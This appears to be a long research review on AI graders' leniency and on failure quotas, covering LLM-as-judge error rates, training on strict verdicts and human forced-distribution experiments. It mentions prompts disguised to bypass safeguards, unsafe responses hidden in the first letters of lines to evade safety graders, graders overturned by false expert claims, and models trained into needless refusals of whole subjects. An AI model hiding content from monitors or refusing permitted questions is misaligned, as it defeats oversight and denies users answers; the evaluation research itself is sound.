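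A detailed account of the work made a grader stricter in Chen and colleagues' study, while graders in *OSReward* were lenient because they relied on such accounts. One likely reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues showed the grader the decisive evidence directly, whereas the graders in *OSReward* had to infer from a few screenshots whether a task was complete. The reviews in Chen and colleagues' study also didn't say which restaurant they described, which made good recommendations hard to confirm. Labeling the reviews by restaurant sharply reduced the false fails but didn't eliminate them. The longer descriptions barely affected the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

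The grader's instructions matter as well: GPT-4o rejected far more correct programs when Jin and Chen asked it to explain its verdict.

The share of failures in the test set shouldn't change how an AI grader treats a single output, but it strongly affects whether missed failures or false alarms are more numerous. Half of Mahmud's designs were buggy, and more than half of the runs in *OSReward* were failures. Failures are usually much rarer in safety evaluations, so a lenient grader can overstate the failure rate there, as in Lee and colleagues' example.

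### Safety verdicts

The studies with the most careful labels mostly concern code and computer tasks, and few report both false-positive and false-negative rates for safety verdicts. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) reports both for 1,250 conversations that people had labeled for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Across the four categories, this gave 5,000 verdicts on the models' responses, of which 146 (2.9%) should have been "harmful" based on those labels.

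GPT-5, acting as grader, passed 76 of the 146 harmful cases (52%) and failed 233 of the 4,854 harmless ones (5%), so it was clearly lenient. Yet it failed 6.1% of all cases, more than twice the true rate of 2.9%. DeepSeek V3.1 failed about 2.4% of all cases, close to the true rate, but missed two thirds of the harmful ones. A quota requiring at least 5% fails would not have changed GPT-5's grades, but would have forced DeepSeek to roughly double its fails.

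Most of GPT-5's errors involved responses that discussed harm in an educational way or merely contained alarming words. It did much better on the users' prompts, where it caught 92% of the harmful cases.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) tested seven specialized safety graders on about 35,000 responses to Chinese prompts that the researchers had disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Six graders caught 23–64% of the unsafe responses and wrongly failed 3–15% of the safe ones. The seventh, PolyGuard, caught 43% of the unsafe responses and failed 69% of the safe ones, so it was more likely to fail a safe response than an unsafe one. All seven missed most of the unsafe responses that spelled out their message in the first letters of successive lines.

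In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of verdicts on human rights, three graders missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. For one of them, Fanar, the ratio of misses to false alarms was between 14 and 20 to one when the prompt contained no examples. Another grader raised false alarms more often than it missed violations.

*Context Over Content* tested three graders in a condition that mentioned no consequences. They passed 4–31% of the overtly harmful responses and 57–67% of the subtly harmful ones, and failed 1–14% of the sound ones. The researchers labeled each response by how they obtained it, so the figures for subtle harm are less certain.

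Most safety graders, then, pass bad outputs at a higher rate than they fail good ones, as supporters of a quota would expect. But the size of this bias varies greatly, and it probably also depends on the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found AI graders more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. They measured consistency without reference answers, so their results don't show whether the graders were too lenient or too strict.

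### What agreement with human labels can show

Researchers often summarize a grader's quality with a single figure for how well it agrees with people. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator judged whether each of 185 responses gave useful help with something harmful. Their agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is a good result, but it does not show whether the remaining errors were mostly false passes or false fails.

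A grader that agrees with humans on most responses can still err mostly toward leniency. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a check of GPT-4o-mini as a grader on 200 responses, half of which it had marked unsafe. It agreed with the human labels on 93% of the 200, which leaves 14 errors. The humans marked 112 responses unsafe, 12 more than the grader did, so 13 of the errors must have been false passes and one a false fail.

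The paper calls its reported rates of harmful responses mild underestimates, but 13 of 100 passing verdicts were wrong, which is a lot when a grader passes most responses. If it passed 90% of a model's responses and 13% of those passes were wrong, the true failure rate would be about 22%, not the reported 10%.

A grader can also agree with people for the wrong reasons. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 older models which was safer, a response or the same response with an apology added at the start. The two were equally safe, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the one with the apology. Graders that agreed more with people were not necessarily harder to fool. If most safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a grader can score well by recognizing apologies, then fail on responses that apologize but still give harmful help.

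Human graders can be lenient too. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, four of the five AI graders scored answers 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points more generously than the experts did, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, scored them 1.1 points more harshly. But only one expert scored each answer, and the Egyptian and Iraqi experts differed in how lenient they were. The comparison measures each AI grader's leniency only relative to these experts, so a grader that matched them perfectly would still be too generous if they were.

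Tests with objective answers can have wrong labels too. Mahmud removed six of the original 120 pairs of designs after finding that the supposedly buggy design worked and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs had accounted for half of the apparent false passes.

### One quota for several graders

Yang and colleagues' results illustrate what would happen if an evaluator applied one quota to several graders. About 20% of the responses in their test were unsafe. The last column below is calculated from that share and each grader's two error rates.

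| Grader | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses failed | All responses failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guard | 26% | 6% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 64% |

A quota requiring graders to fail at least 20% of responses would make NeMo Guard fail twice as many as it does now. About one in six of the responses it currently passes is unsafe, so if it chose the extra fails at random, about five in six would be wrong. Choosing them by its scores may well be more accurate, but the quota doesn't guarantee that. The same quota would not affect YuFeng-XGuard, which passes more than a third of the unsafe responses, or PolyGuard, which passes more than half of them.

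An exact quota of 20% would remove more than two thirds of PolyGuard's fails. Fewer than one in seven of its current fails are correct, so most of the remaining ones would still be wrong unless its underlying scores are much better than its verdicts.

One advantage of an exact quota over a general instruction to be stricter is that it can correct errors in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about 47% of the runs in *OSReward*, where the true share was 57%, and about 54% of Mahmud's designs, where it was 50%. If the evaluator somehow knew the true shares, exact quotas set to them would make it stricter on the first task and more lenient on the second. A flat rule to fail at least 10% of outputs would change nothing in either case.

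## Experiments that make AI graders stricter

Yue and Vance came close to testing a failure quota when they made AI graders accept a fixed share of answers, then trained other models on the verdicts. For each trivia question, these models could answer or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" half a point, so answering earned more points on average only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

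The researchers trained the two main models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 750 questions per run and then tested them on about 750 new ones. Across 814 runs, they varied the grader. In 203 runs it was an answer key, usually with random errors added. Many others used AI graders built on open models, which were given only the question and the model's answer. Some used Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, or a grader that was also given the correct answer.

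Models trained with lenient graders learned to guess. At their default thresholds, the four main open graders accepted 62–87% of the untrained models' answers on one question set, including 18–55% of the wrong ones. Yue and Vance therefore raised each grader's threshold until it accepted about 50% or 35% of the answers, or as many as the answer key did. Accepting 35% of the answers amounts to a failure quota of 65%.

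### When a tighter threshold helped

The table shows how models trained with the grader Qwen3.5-9B scored on new questions from PopQA, one of the three question sets. The score, out of 100, is the reward a model would have earned from correct verdicts.

| Trained model | Answers the grader accepted | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% (default) | 62% | 31% | 7% | 65.5 |
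| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 49% | 9% | 42% | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 35% | 2% | 63% | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% (default) | 81% | 18% | 1% | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 68% | 6% | 26% | 81.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 50% | 2% | 48% | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 38% | under 1% | 61% | 69.0 |

Failing about half of the answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by five points and lowered Llama's by seven, probably because Llama made fewer mistakes before training. About 17% of its answers were wrong then, compared with 35% of Qwen2.5-7B's. A grader that failed half of each model's answers therefore had to reject at least 41% of Llama's right answers and 26% of Qwen2.5-7B's.

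The other question sets fit this explanation. On NQ-open, the hardest set for both models, even the strictest threshold raised scores from the default's 50.2 to 60.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 61.2 to 63.8 for Llama.

### The lost capitals

The scores did not show that training made the models stop naming many capitals of former states. Yue and Vance noticed the graders' uncertainty about these capitals and wrote new questions about 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama could name 187 of the former capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the Qwen grader at its strictest threshold, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it could name before, but only 1% of the present-day ones. With the other three graders, it lost 89–94% of the former capitals, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 53–82%.

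When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the questions it had refused, so it had retained most of the answers.

A model that refuses most questions will refuse many capitals anyway, so Yue and Vance needed a comparison. They trained models with the answer key but rejected some right answers at random, then picked the runs in which the models said "I don't know" about as often as those trained by the strict graders. Under random rejections, Llama lost about 50% of the former capitals and Qwen2.5-7B lost 19%. Across all new questions, the two kinds of training caused about the same number of needless refusals (25.5 per 100 questions with strict graders and 26.6 with random rejections), but the strict graders concentrated them in the subjects where they tended to reject answers.

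The same thing happened with questions that asked which country a place is in. Llama models trained by the strict graders refused 83% of the questions they had reliably answered before. The figure was 42% with random rejections and 3% with the plain answer key.

Much of the damage began at milder thresholds. When the Qwen and Mistral graders accepted only as many of Llama's answers as were correct according to the answer key, Llama refused 42% and 38% of the questions about former capitals, compared with 4–5% under random rejections. With the Gemma and OLMo graders, it refused only 3% and 7%. These averages are rough, since individual runs with the Qwen grader ranged from 10% to 68%.

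Matching the answer key was considerably stricter than setting a quota at the true failure rate. Only listed answers counted as correct under the key, and the matched graders accepted about 64% of Llama's answers. After Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the answers the key had rejected, 83% of all Llama's answers counted as right. The graders were therefore failing about 36% of the answers when only 17% were wrong.

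No grader showed such a loss at any threshold that forced it to reject less than 5% of the right answers. Every clear loss occurred where the threshold forced a grader to reject at least 22% of them. A failure quota seems dangerous when it is set well above the true failure rate.

### Twelve verdicts

Very few verdicts caused the loss. Llama correctly answered 12 of the 17 training questions about capitals of former states. Yue and Vance replaced the live grader with a fixed list of verdicts copied from the strict Mistral grader, then changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. With all 12 accepted, Llama later refused 31% of the new questions about former capitals. With four rejected, it refused 85%, and with all 12 rejected, it refused 97%.

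Each of those figures averages only two runs, and the two runs with no rejections gave 9% and 54%. A repeat with a milder list and three runs per condition gave a clearer result. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former capitals when the list accepted the 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them. In both conditions, Llama said "I don't know" to 6–8% of the ordinary test questions, so a developer watching the overall refusal rate would not have noticed the difference.

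Llama also treated former and present-day states more differently than the graders used to train it did. When Llama answered correctly, the strict OLMo grader still rejected 84% of the answers if the question concerned a former state, compared with 46% if the state still exists. After training, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

Lenient verdicts did more limited harm. When a grader rewarded a wrong answer, the model tended to memorize it for that one question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. But errors, including false passes, could spread if they followed a pattern the model could recognize, such as a subject or a style of answer. For example, a grader that rewarded long wrong answers produced models that gave long answers everywhere.

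This damage occurs only if someone trains a model on the verdicts. In an evaluation with no training, rejecting those 12 answers would add 1.6 percentage points to the failure rate on 750 questions. Developers who use failed outputs to guide the next round of training face a larger risk. Yue and Vance recommend counting a grader's rejections for each kind of question before training, and the model's refusals for each kind afterwards.

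### Better graders under the same limit

Combining graders did not protect the capitals. A majority vote of five graders separated right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, with a discrimination of 0.96 on Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 0.90 on Llama's. But when Yue and Vance made the group accept only 35% of the answers, it rejected ten or eleven of the 12 training answers about former states, because too many of the graders gave low ratings to the same answers. Llama lost 95% of the category and Qwen2.5-7B lost 85%.

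The jury might have done better without the fixed share. The researchers calculated that if it let through as many wrong answers as single graders did at the 50% threshold, it would reject only two to four of the 12 answers, compared with four to eight for the single graders. They did not train a model with this looser jury, so it is unknown whether it would have saved the category.

Even when the Qwen grader could see the correct answer, letting it accept only 35% of the answers led Llama to refuse about 73% of the former capitals. Llama lost none of them when the same grader used its default threshold. Neither model lost any capitals when Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded without a fixed share.

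Yue and Vance also tried other ways to teach restraint. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.5 to 0.85 avoided the extra loss of capitals, but with the lenient Qwen grader, Qwen2.5-7B still gave twice as many wrong answers as it did with the answer key. A better option used no outside grader. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model and rewarded the most common one if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Models trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, and they lost only 9–11% of the former capitals.

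These experiments differ from safety evaluations. The questions had short factual answers, and the trained models were small. Yue and Vance set each threshold once, using answers from before training, whereas a quota may apply to every batch.

The researchers also tried a safety version of the experiment. Two untrained models responded to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, and two graders scored the responses. The graders' rejections of harmless responses did not cluster in any category, so the task could not test the effect, and they trained no models on it. Strict safety grading might still teach a model to refuse a whole harmless subject.

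### Asking for strictness in words

Changing a grader's instructions is easier than adjusting its threshold, which requires access to its scores. Yue and Vance told the Qwen grader to accept an answer only if it was fully correct and the grader was certain of it. This reduced the share of answers it accepted only slightly, from 70% to 68% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 80% to 76% for Llama.

Longer instructions had more effect in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), which tested ten graders. The graders checked 600 answers to very hard exam questions against the correct answers. False passes made up 81.3% of their errors with a minimal prompt, but 52.4% with a long prompt containing rules, steps and 14 worked examples.

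Accuracy hardly changed and averaged 96.5%, or about 21 errors in 600 verdicts. At that error rate, the short prompt would produce about 17 false passes and 4 false fails, and the long prompt about 11 false passes and 10 false fails. The long prompt mainly shifted errors from false passes to false fails.

The long prompt was also stricter, since its instructions were to fail a response for a single critical error, even if the final answer looked plausible. The correct labels also came largely from the graders. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, and took the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of them agreed. A mistake that nearly all the graders made would count as a correct verdict.

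The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. On answers where nearly all the combinations agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 was a false fail and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false pass. Gemini may have favored the answers because another Gemini model wrote them. More reasoning effort did not make the graders stricter or more accurate.

OpenAI found a similar tradeoff in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model it trained to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. When researchers made it look harder for problems, it reported more invented bugs along with the real ones. Newer models can do well at both catching errors and avoiding false alarms, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did on Mahmud's hardware designs, though other graders in that test still rejected many correct designs.

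Telling a grader to play a strict character has less predictable effects. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested five small models as judges of answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions, under strict, lenient and other personas. The strict persona cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when the model reasoned at length before its verdict. The researchers think it began to second-guess correct answers. The lenient persona cut LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6% when the model gave one-word verdicts.

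The stronger Qwen3-14B's accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points under either persona. The personas may still have affected its verdicts, since fewer false passes can be offset by more false fails, or the reverse, without changing accuracy. When giving one-word verdicts, Qwen3-4B became more accurate under both the strict and the lenient persona, so strictness alone can't explain its improvement.

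The tone of a prompt can change how strict a grader is. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, had eight models rate how relevant passages were to search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3, using prompts that ranged from rude to deferential. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash showed a clear pattern. With neutral wording, its scores averaged 0.54 points above those of human assessors. Both the rudest and the most deferential prompts made it stricter, and its agreement with the assessors rose from 0.43 to 0.48 on weighted Cohen's kappa.

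Zhang and Li argue that the wording made the model stricter without improving its judgment. The model had been more lenient than the assessors, so becoming stricter brought it closer to them. With more generous assessors, the same shift could have reduced agreement. The quality of the passage rankings barely changed for any of the eight models, which also suggests that tone affected their thresholds more than their ability to tell better passages from worse ones. The rude prompts also told the models not to bother with explanations, so rudeness may not be the whole cause.

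### Stricter written policies

Graders respond more consistently to a change in the rules they apply. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) wrote two versions of a safety policy that covered the same risks. The strict version used terms such as "must not" and "any violation", and the lenient one used "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations". Five AI graders used each version to judge 200 records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe. Switching from strict to lenient changed 32–71% of the verdicts, depending on the grader, and 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe.

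Those percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Ambiguous cases are only about 10% of the dataset, but the researchers wanted to study them and made them half of the main sample.

The wide range makes it hard to aim for a particular failure rate. The same switch affected DeepSeek-V3.2 more than twice as much as Claude Haiku 4.5. Some changes that should have made no difference also affected verdicts. Weng and colleagues found that moving the policy's exceptions to the front, without changing their meaning, changed 9.1 percentage points more of DeepSeek's verdicts than rerunning the original prompt did. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model they tested, showed no such excess.

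Irrelevant official details, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed 2.5–10.5% of the verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. An evaluator could therefore make a grader stricter by accident.

A quota controls the number of fails much more precisely than a written policy can. But a policy sets an absolute standard, so a developer can check a disputed verdict against it.

### Telling the grader that the work failed

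Announcing a quota also tells a grader that some of the outputs are bad. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a false claim about output quality can sway a grader. Four AI graders judged whether agents had completed their tasks, and could use tools to inspect the results, for example by running code or querying a database. The researchers recorded each grader's verdict on a piece of work, then repeated the grading with an added sentence claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

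The table shows how often the false claim overturned a verdict that had been correct.

| Tasks | False claim of failure | False claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command line | 28% | 5% |
| Software repair | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five sets, it was easier to persuade the graders to fail good work than to pass bad work. Brown and colleagues suggest that software repair may have been the exception because the records of successful repairs included passing tests, which are hard to explain away, or because the models had seen this well-known benchmark in training.

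The graders often had the right evidence. In one case, a grader confirmed that an agent had correctly added all 200 customer records to a database, then failed the work out of deference to the expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 followed this pattern in 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals, respectively. If every false claim favored the wrong verdict, Opus's accuracy would fall from 76% to 47%, and Sonnet's from 75% to 67%. Even a remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average.

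Telling Sonnet that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%. But it also reduced the share of mistakes corrected from 30% to 12%, because claims that happened to be true had led Sonnet to correct some of its mistakes.

The wording of the claim mattered too. In a separate test, Sonnet went through failed work and marked which of seven or nine types of error it contained. When told that all the types were present, Sonnet marked 46–65% of those it had previously left unmarked. When told that they had been flagged and should be checked, it marked only 22–24%. Using "definitely" in the prompt led to nearly three times as many additional marks as using "possibly". The researchers had no correct labels for the error types, so some of the additions may have been justified.

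This suggests that a quota written into a grader's prompt could be risky. "Five of these fifty outputs fail" states that failures exist, unlike "check each output for these faults." If the number is too high, a grader might wrongly conclude that sound work fails and write a convincing reason for it, which would make the error harder to spot than one caused by a raised threshold. But a quota doesn't identify which outputs are bad, so it may sway a grader less than a claim about a specific output.

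None of these experiments told a grader how many outputs had to fail. A direct test would have the same grader judge batches of outputs whose correct verdicts are known, with and without a quota, and vary how many outputs in each batch deserve to fail. If the quota helped the grader tell good outputs from bad, the grader would catch more real failures with the quota than if it scored the outputs without one and the same number of lowest-scoring outputs were failed.

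## Laboratory experiments with human raters

Economists have tested a rule much like a failure quota on human supervisors. In *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (2013), Berger, Harbring and Sliwka compared supervisors who could grade freely with supervisors who had to follow a set distribution of grades. They mainly examined how much the workers produced under each rule, not how accurate the grades were.

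### A forced distribution among three workers

*The Complementary Use of Experiments and Field Data to Evaluate Management Practices* (Kampkötter and Sliwka, 2015) describes the design. Participants first did a tedious task for a fixed payment per item, and the researchers used the results to form groups of three workers with similar ability. Each group got a supervisor, and the four stayed together for eight rounds.

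In every round, the workers did the task, and then the whole group saw each worker's output. The supervisor graded each worker from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and workers learned only their own grade. A 1 earned a €10 bonus and a 5 earned nothing, though only one randomly drawn round counted for payment. Supervisors did not pay the bonuses themselves, and they earned more when their workers produced more.

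Supervisors who could grade freely gave more than 80% of workers a 1 or a 2, the two best grades, and fewer than 10% a 4 or a 5. Under the forced distribution, supervisors had to give one worker a 1 or a 2, one a 3, and one a 4 or a 5. Most gave the better grade where they had a choice, picking a 1 over a 2 and a 4 over a 5.

The forced distribution raised output by about 6%, and by 12% in a variant where supervisors paid part of the bonuses. According to Kampkötter and Sliwka, workers under free grading apparently eased off once they noticed that they got good bonuses anyway. The 2010 version of *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* adds that workers produced more after a supervisor had differentiated voluntarily. The compulsion may therefore have helped mainly because so few supervisors differentiated on their own.

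The gain was less clear among participants who had first worked under free grading. In another variant, where workers could block a colleague's screen for 20 seconds by giving up 3 seconds on their own, groups produced less under the forced distribution than under free grading.

Because the supervisors saw exactly what everyone had produced, they knew who had done least, yet they still gave that person a good grade. In the terms used for AI graders, their discrimination was perfect and their threshold was lenient. A quota suits this kind of leniency best, because the grader already knows which items are worst and needs only a reason to act on that knowledge. It is less suited to a grader who overlooks a dangerous omission in a medical answer, because that grader does not know the answer is bad.

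The experiment also had no fixed standard for what deserved a 4. If three well-matched workers all did well, one of them still got a bad grade. The results did not count that as an error, whereas a safety evaluation would have to count it as a false fail.

### Working alone and working together

The sabotage option was artificial, but competition can also damage ordinary cooperation. *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration* (Loberg, Nüesch and Foege, 2021) reports three experiments, each with 20 teams of three workers and a supervisor over ten rounds. In the first two, the workers sorted cards into sequences as fast as they could, using either separate piles or a shared one. The supervisor divided €45 among them after every round. Some supervisors could divide it as they liked, while others had to give €30 to one worker, €15 to another and nothing to the third.

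In the third experiment, the workers estimated figures such as the population of Brazil. Each held a piece of information the others lacked, so they could work out the answer only by sharing it in a chatroom. The supervisor saw each worker's estimate but not the chat, and divided €60, with a forced split of €40, €20 and nothing.

| Outcome | Free split | Forced split |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alone, time taken | 314 seconds | 274 seconds |
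| Sorting as a team, time taken | 395 seconds | 472 seconds |
| Estimating, average error | 8.1% | 20.6% |
| Estimating, useful chat statements per person and round | 8.2 | 5.2 |

People who worked alone finished 13% sooner under the forced split without making more sorting errors, while teams took 19% longer. Task-related statements in the chatroom clearly dropped, but the drop in small talk was not statistically significant when the researchers compared team averages. Workers seem to have held back information that would have helped a rival. They also rated the forced split as less fair in both cooperative tasks, by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. When they worked alone, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

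These experiments are better evidence about equal treatment than about leniency, because the pool was fixed and no supervisor could be generous to everyone. When supervisors could choose freely, they mostly split the pool evenly or nearly so, and 70% of the payments in the estimating task were exactly €20. When the team sorted cards together, the supervisor could watch but had no measure of what each person contributed, so the forced ranking must have been partly guesswork. A grader who has to fail two of twenty outputs that all look fine would have to guess in much the same way.

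Forced ratings do not always harm teamwork. Sinnemann, Brkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Right Way*, found that groups doing creative work came up with better ideas, and chose better among them, when the supervisor had to use forced ratings. Videos showed less free riding, more time spent talking and more interruptions. The task may explain why this result differs from the chatroom result, since people can gain credit for ideas they voice in a discussion but gained none for sharing information in the hidden chat. Neither study compared the two tasks to test this explanation.

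### Missed rewards and undeserved ones

A quota trades false passes for false fails, so it matters which error discourages the people being judged more. *Loss Averse Agents and Lenient Supervisors in Performance Appraisal* (Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli, 2016) tested this with 84 participants in Rome, who counted the digit 1 in tables of numbers. After a ten-minute trial, each participant worked for 40 more minutes and was offered €6.60 for reaching a personal target, set at 90% of their pace in the trial.

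Before starting, participants said whether they would do the work under each of three contracts. The fair contract rewarded only those who reached the target, and all of them. Under the severe contract, people who reached the target had an 80% chance of getting no reward, and people who skipped the work never got one. Under the lenient contract, everyone who reached the target got the reward, but so did 80% of those who skipped the work. One contract, chosen at random, then took effect.

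Under both flawed contracts, working raised a person's chance of a €6.60 reward by 20 percentage points, from 0 to 20% under the severe contract and from 80% to 100% under the lenient one. This raised expected earnings by 0.2 × €6.60 = €1.32, so someone who cared only about average earnings would have made the same choice in both cases.

Across all sessions, with and without a base wage, 87% of participants chose to work under the fair contract, 67% under the lenient one and 44% under the severe one. Marchegiani and colleagues explain the gap between the lenient and severe contracts by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Under the severe contract, people who work risk disappointment, while under the lenient one that risk falls on people who skip the work. Fear of regret would produce the same pattern.

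Leniency reduced effort here, as it did in the experiment by Berger and colleagues, but wrongly withholding a reward reduced it about twice as much. However, both error rates were 80%, far higher than a sensible evaluator would accept, and the "supervisor" was a computer program following fixed odds. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to bad verdicts, but not why a human rater would give them.

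### Why raters are lenient

Human raters have several motives for leniency. Kampkötter and Sliwka point out that a supervisor who likes an employee can raise that person's pay with the firm's money. A bad grade also takes more explaining than a good one and can start a quarrel. In a laboratory experiment they cite, workers gave up some of their own money to punish supervisors who rated their work lower than the workers themselves did, even when the rating did not affect pay.

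Familiarity also makes raters more lenient. In a call center with objective performance records, employees who had worked longer with their supervisor or belonged to a smaller team got better ratings for the same performance. An outside evaluator who has tested several generations of one company's models might become more lenient too.

Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, put some of these motives into a model. A rater works out the best estimate of a worker's performance from the evidence and then adds a bonus for kindness:

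leniency = s(B + b) / (c + C)

In the numerator, s is how much the rater cares about the worker, B is the money the worker gets per rating point, and b is the satisfaction the worker takes in each point. In the denominator, c is the rater's own wish to be accurate and C is the strength of any payment for accuracy. Tying the worker's pay to the rating increases the numerator, and paying the rater for accuracy increases the denominator.

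In an online test of the model, 780 workers typed out text from hard-to-read images. The images came in ten pages of ten, and the time limit varied from page to page. Other people then acted as supervisors. Each saw one worker's results on either one page or four and estimated the percentage of all 100 images that the worker had entered correctly.

The six treatments differed in whether the worker could earn up to $2 more depending on the rating, whether the supervisor lost money for being wrong, and how many pages the supervisor saw.

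| Worker's pay depends on rating | Supervisor paid for accuracy | Pages seen | True average | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 42.6 | 43.2 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 42.8 | 51.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 42.4 | 46.7 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 42.7 | 50.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 42.3 | 45.6 |

Supervisors rated workers accurately on average when nothing depended on the rating, but overrated them by almost 9 points when the worker's pay depended on it, even though the two were strangers who would never meet. Paying supervisors for accuracy cut the overrating to about 4 points. Overrating a worker by 10 points gave the worker only 20 cents more and cost the supervisor only 4 cents.

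The bonuses also made ratings less informative about true performance, even for a reader who knew about the bias. In the model, this happens because raters care about workers to different degrees, so a rating of 60 can come from a strict rater judging a good worker or a kind rater judging a mediocre one. If every rater added the same 9 points, an employer could subtract them without losing information. The bonuses therefore reduced something close to discrimination as well as moving the threshold.

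In this model, if a lenient rater adds the same amount to every score, the ranking within that rater's batch stays correct, and a quota that fails the bottom tenth of each batch cancels the leniency. This works only if each rater judges many items and the batches are about equally good. The experiment could not test this because each supervisor rated only one worker.

Seeing four pages made supervisors' ratings more informative but hardly less generous. The variance of the ratings was also 1.8 to 2.6 times that of the workers' true performance. Supervisors may have read too much into the few pages they saw, perhaps without allowing for the different time limits. A rule about the share of low ratings would not give them the evidence they lacked.

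Contrary to the model's prediction, supervisors who cared more about others, as measured by a separate test in which they divided money, were not more lenient when pay was at stake. They spent longer on the rating and were more accurate. In the experiment by Berger and colleagues, however, more altruistic supervisors did give more lenient grades. Because the results conflict, choosing less altruistic raters is not a reliable way to reduce leniency.

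### Does forcing make ratings more accurate?

The studies that Mead and Sibbing cited favored relative ratings over absolute ones, but newer evidence weighs against forced ratings for qualities that are hard to measure.

In *Forced rating systems from employee and supervisor perspectives*, Cardinaels and Feichter (2021) had employees do a creative task while supervisors rated them either freely or under a forced distribution. Under the forced distribution, the ratings depended less on actual creativity and more on eloquent writing and strategic gaming by the employees. Supervisors who must separate people but can't easily tell who was more creative may well rely on whatever differences they can see.

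Forced ratings did not make up for this by improving performance or effort. Employees reported more stress and showed more of it on biological measures, and extra effort improved creativity less among stressed employees. A further online experiment confirmed that forced ratings work differently when supervisors have to judge quality than when an objective measure exists. This probably explains much of the contrast with the results of Berger and colleagues, in whose experiment supervisors could read each worker's output directly.

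Grading a safety evaluation is often more like judging creativity than counting finished items. For example, a grader may have to judge whether an answer about a drug dose withheld too much. AI graders already give credit for surface features such as apologies and tidy code. If a quota made graders rely more on these features, a harmful but polished answer could pass while graders failed a sound but clumsy one to meet the quota.

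*Rater Reactions to Forced Distribution Rating Systems* (Bull, Schleicher and Green, 2008) reports two experiments in which raters found a forced distribution harder to use and less fair than an ordinary rating scale. They objected more when the people they rated had performed similarly, and when the ratings served administrative purposes. How difficult and fair raters found the system also affected how confident they felt about giving feedback and about using the system again.

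The raters' complaint about similar performances is reasonable, because a fixed share forces arbitrary choices between them. This would happen often when testing a model that is nearly ready for release, since most of its outputs should be acceptable. But raters' discomfort is weak evidence about accuracy, because a lenient rater would presumably also dislike a rule that corrected the leniency.

Asking raters for reasons seems to help more directly. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance*, 247 students watched videos of four simulated subordinates. The researchers had set each subordinate's true score by choosing the mix of good and bad scenes, so they could check the ratings against it. Students who had to justify their ratings in writing to the experimenter were more accurate.

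This result complicates one argument for a quota, that graders can answer an angry developer by pointing to the rule. A grader who can do that has less need to explain why an output failed. An evaluator could still require a written reason for every fail, but if an output failed only to fill the quota, an honest reason would be that the quota required it.

### Who plays the worker in an AI evaluation

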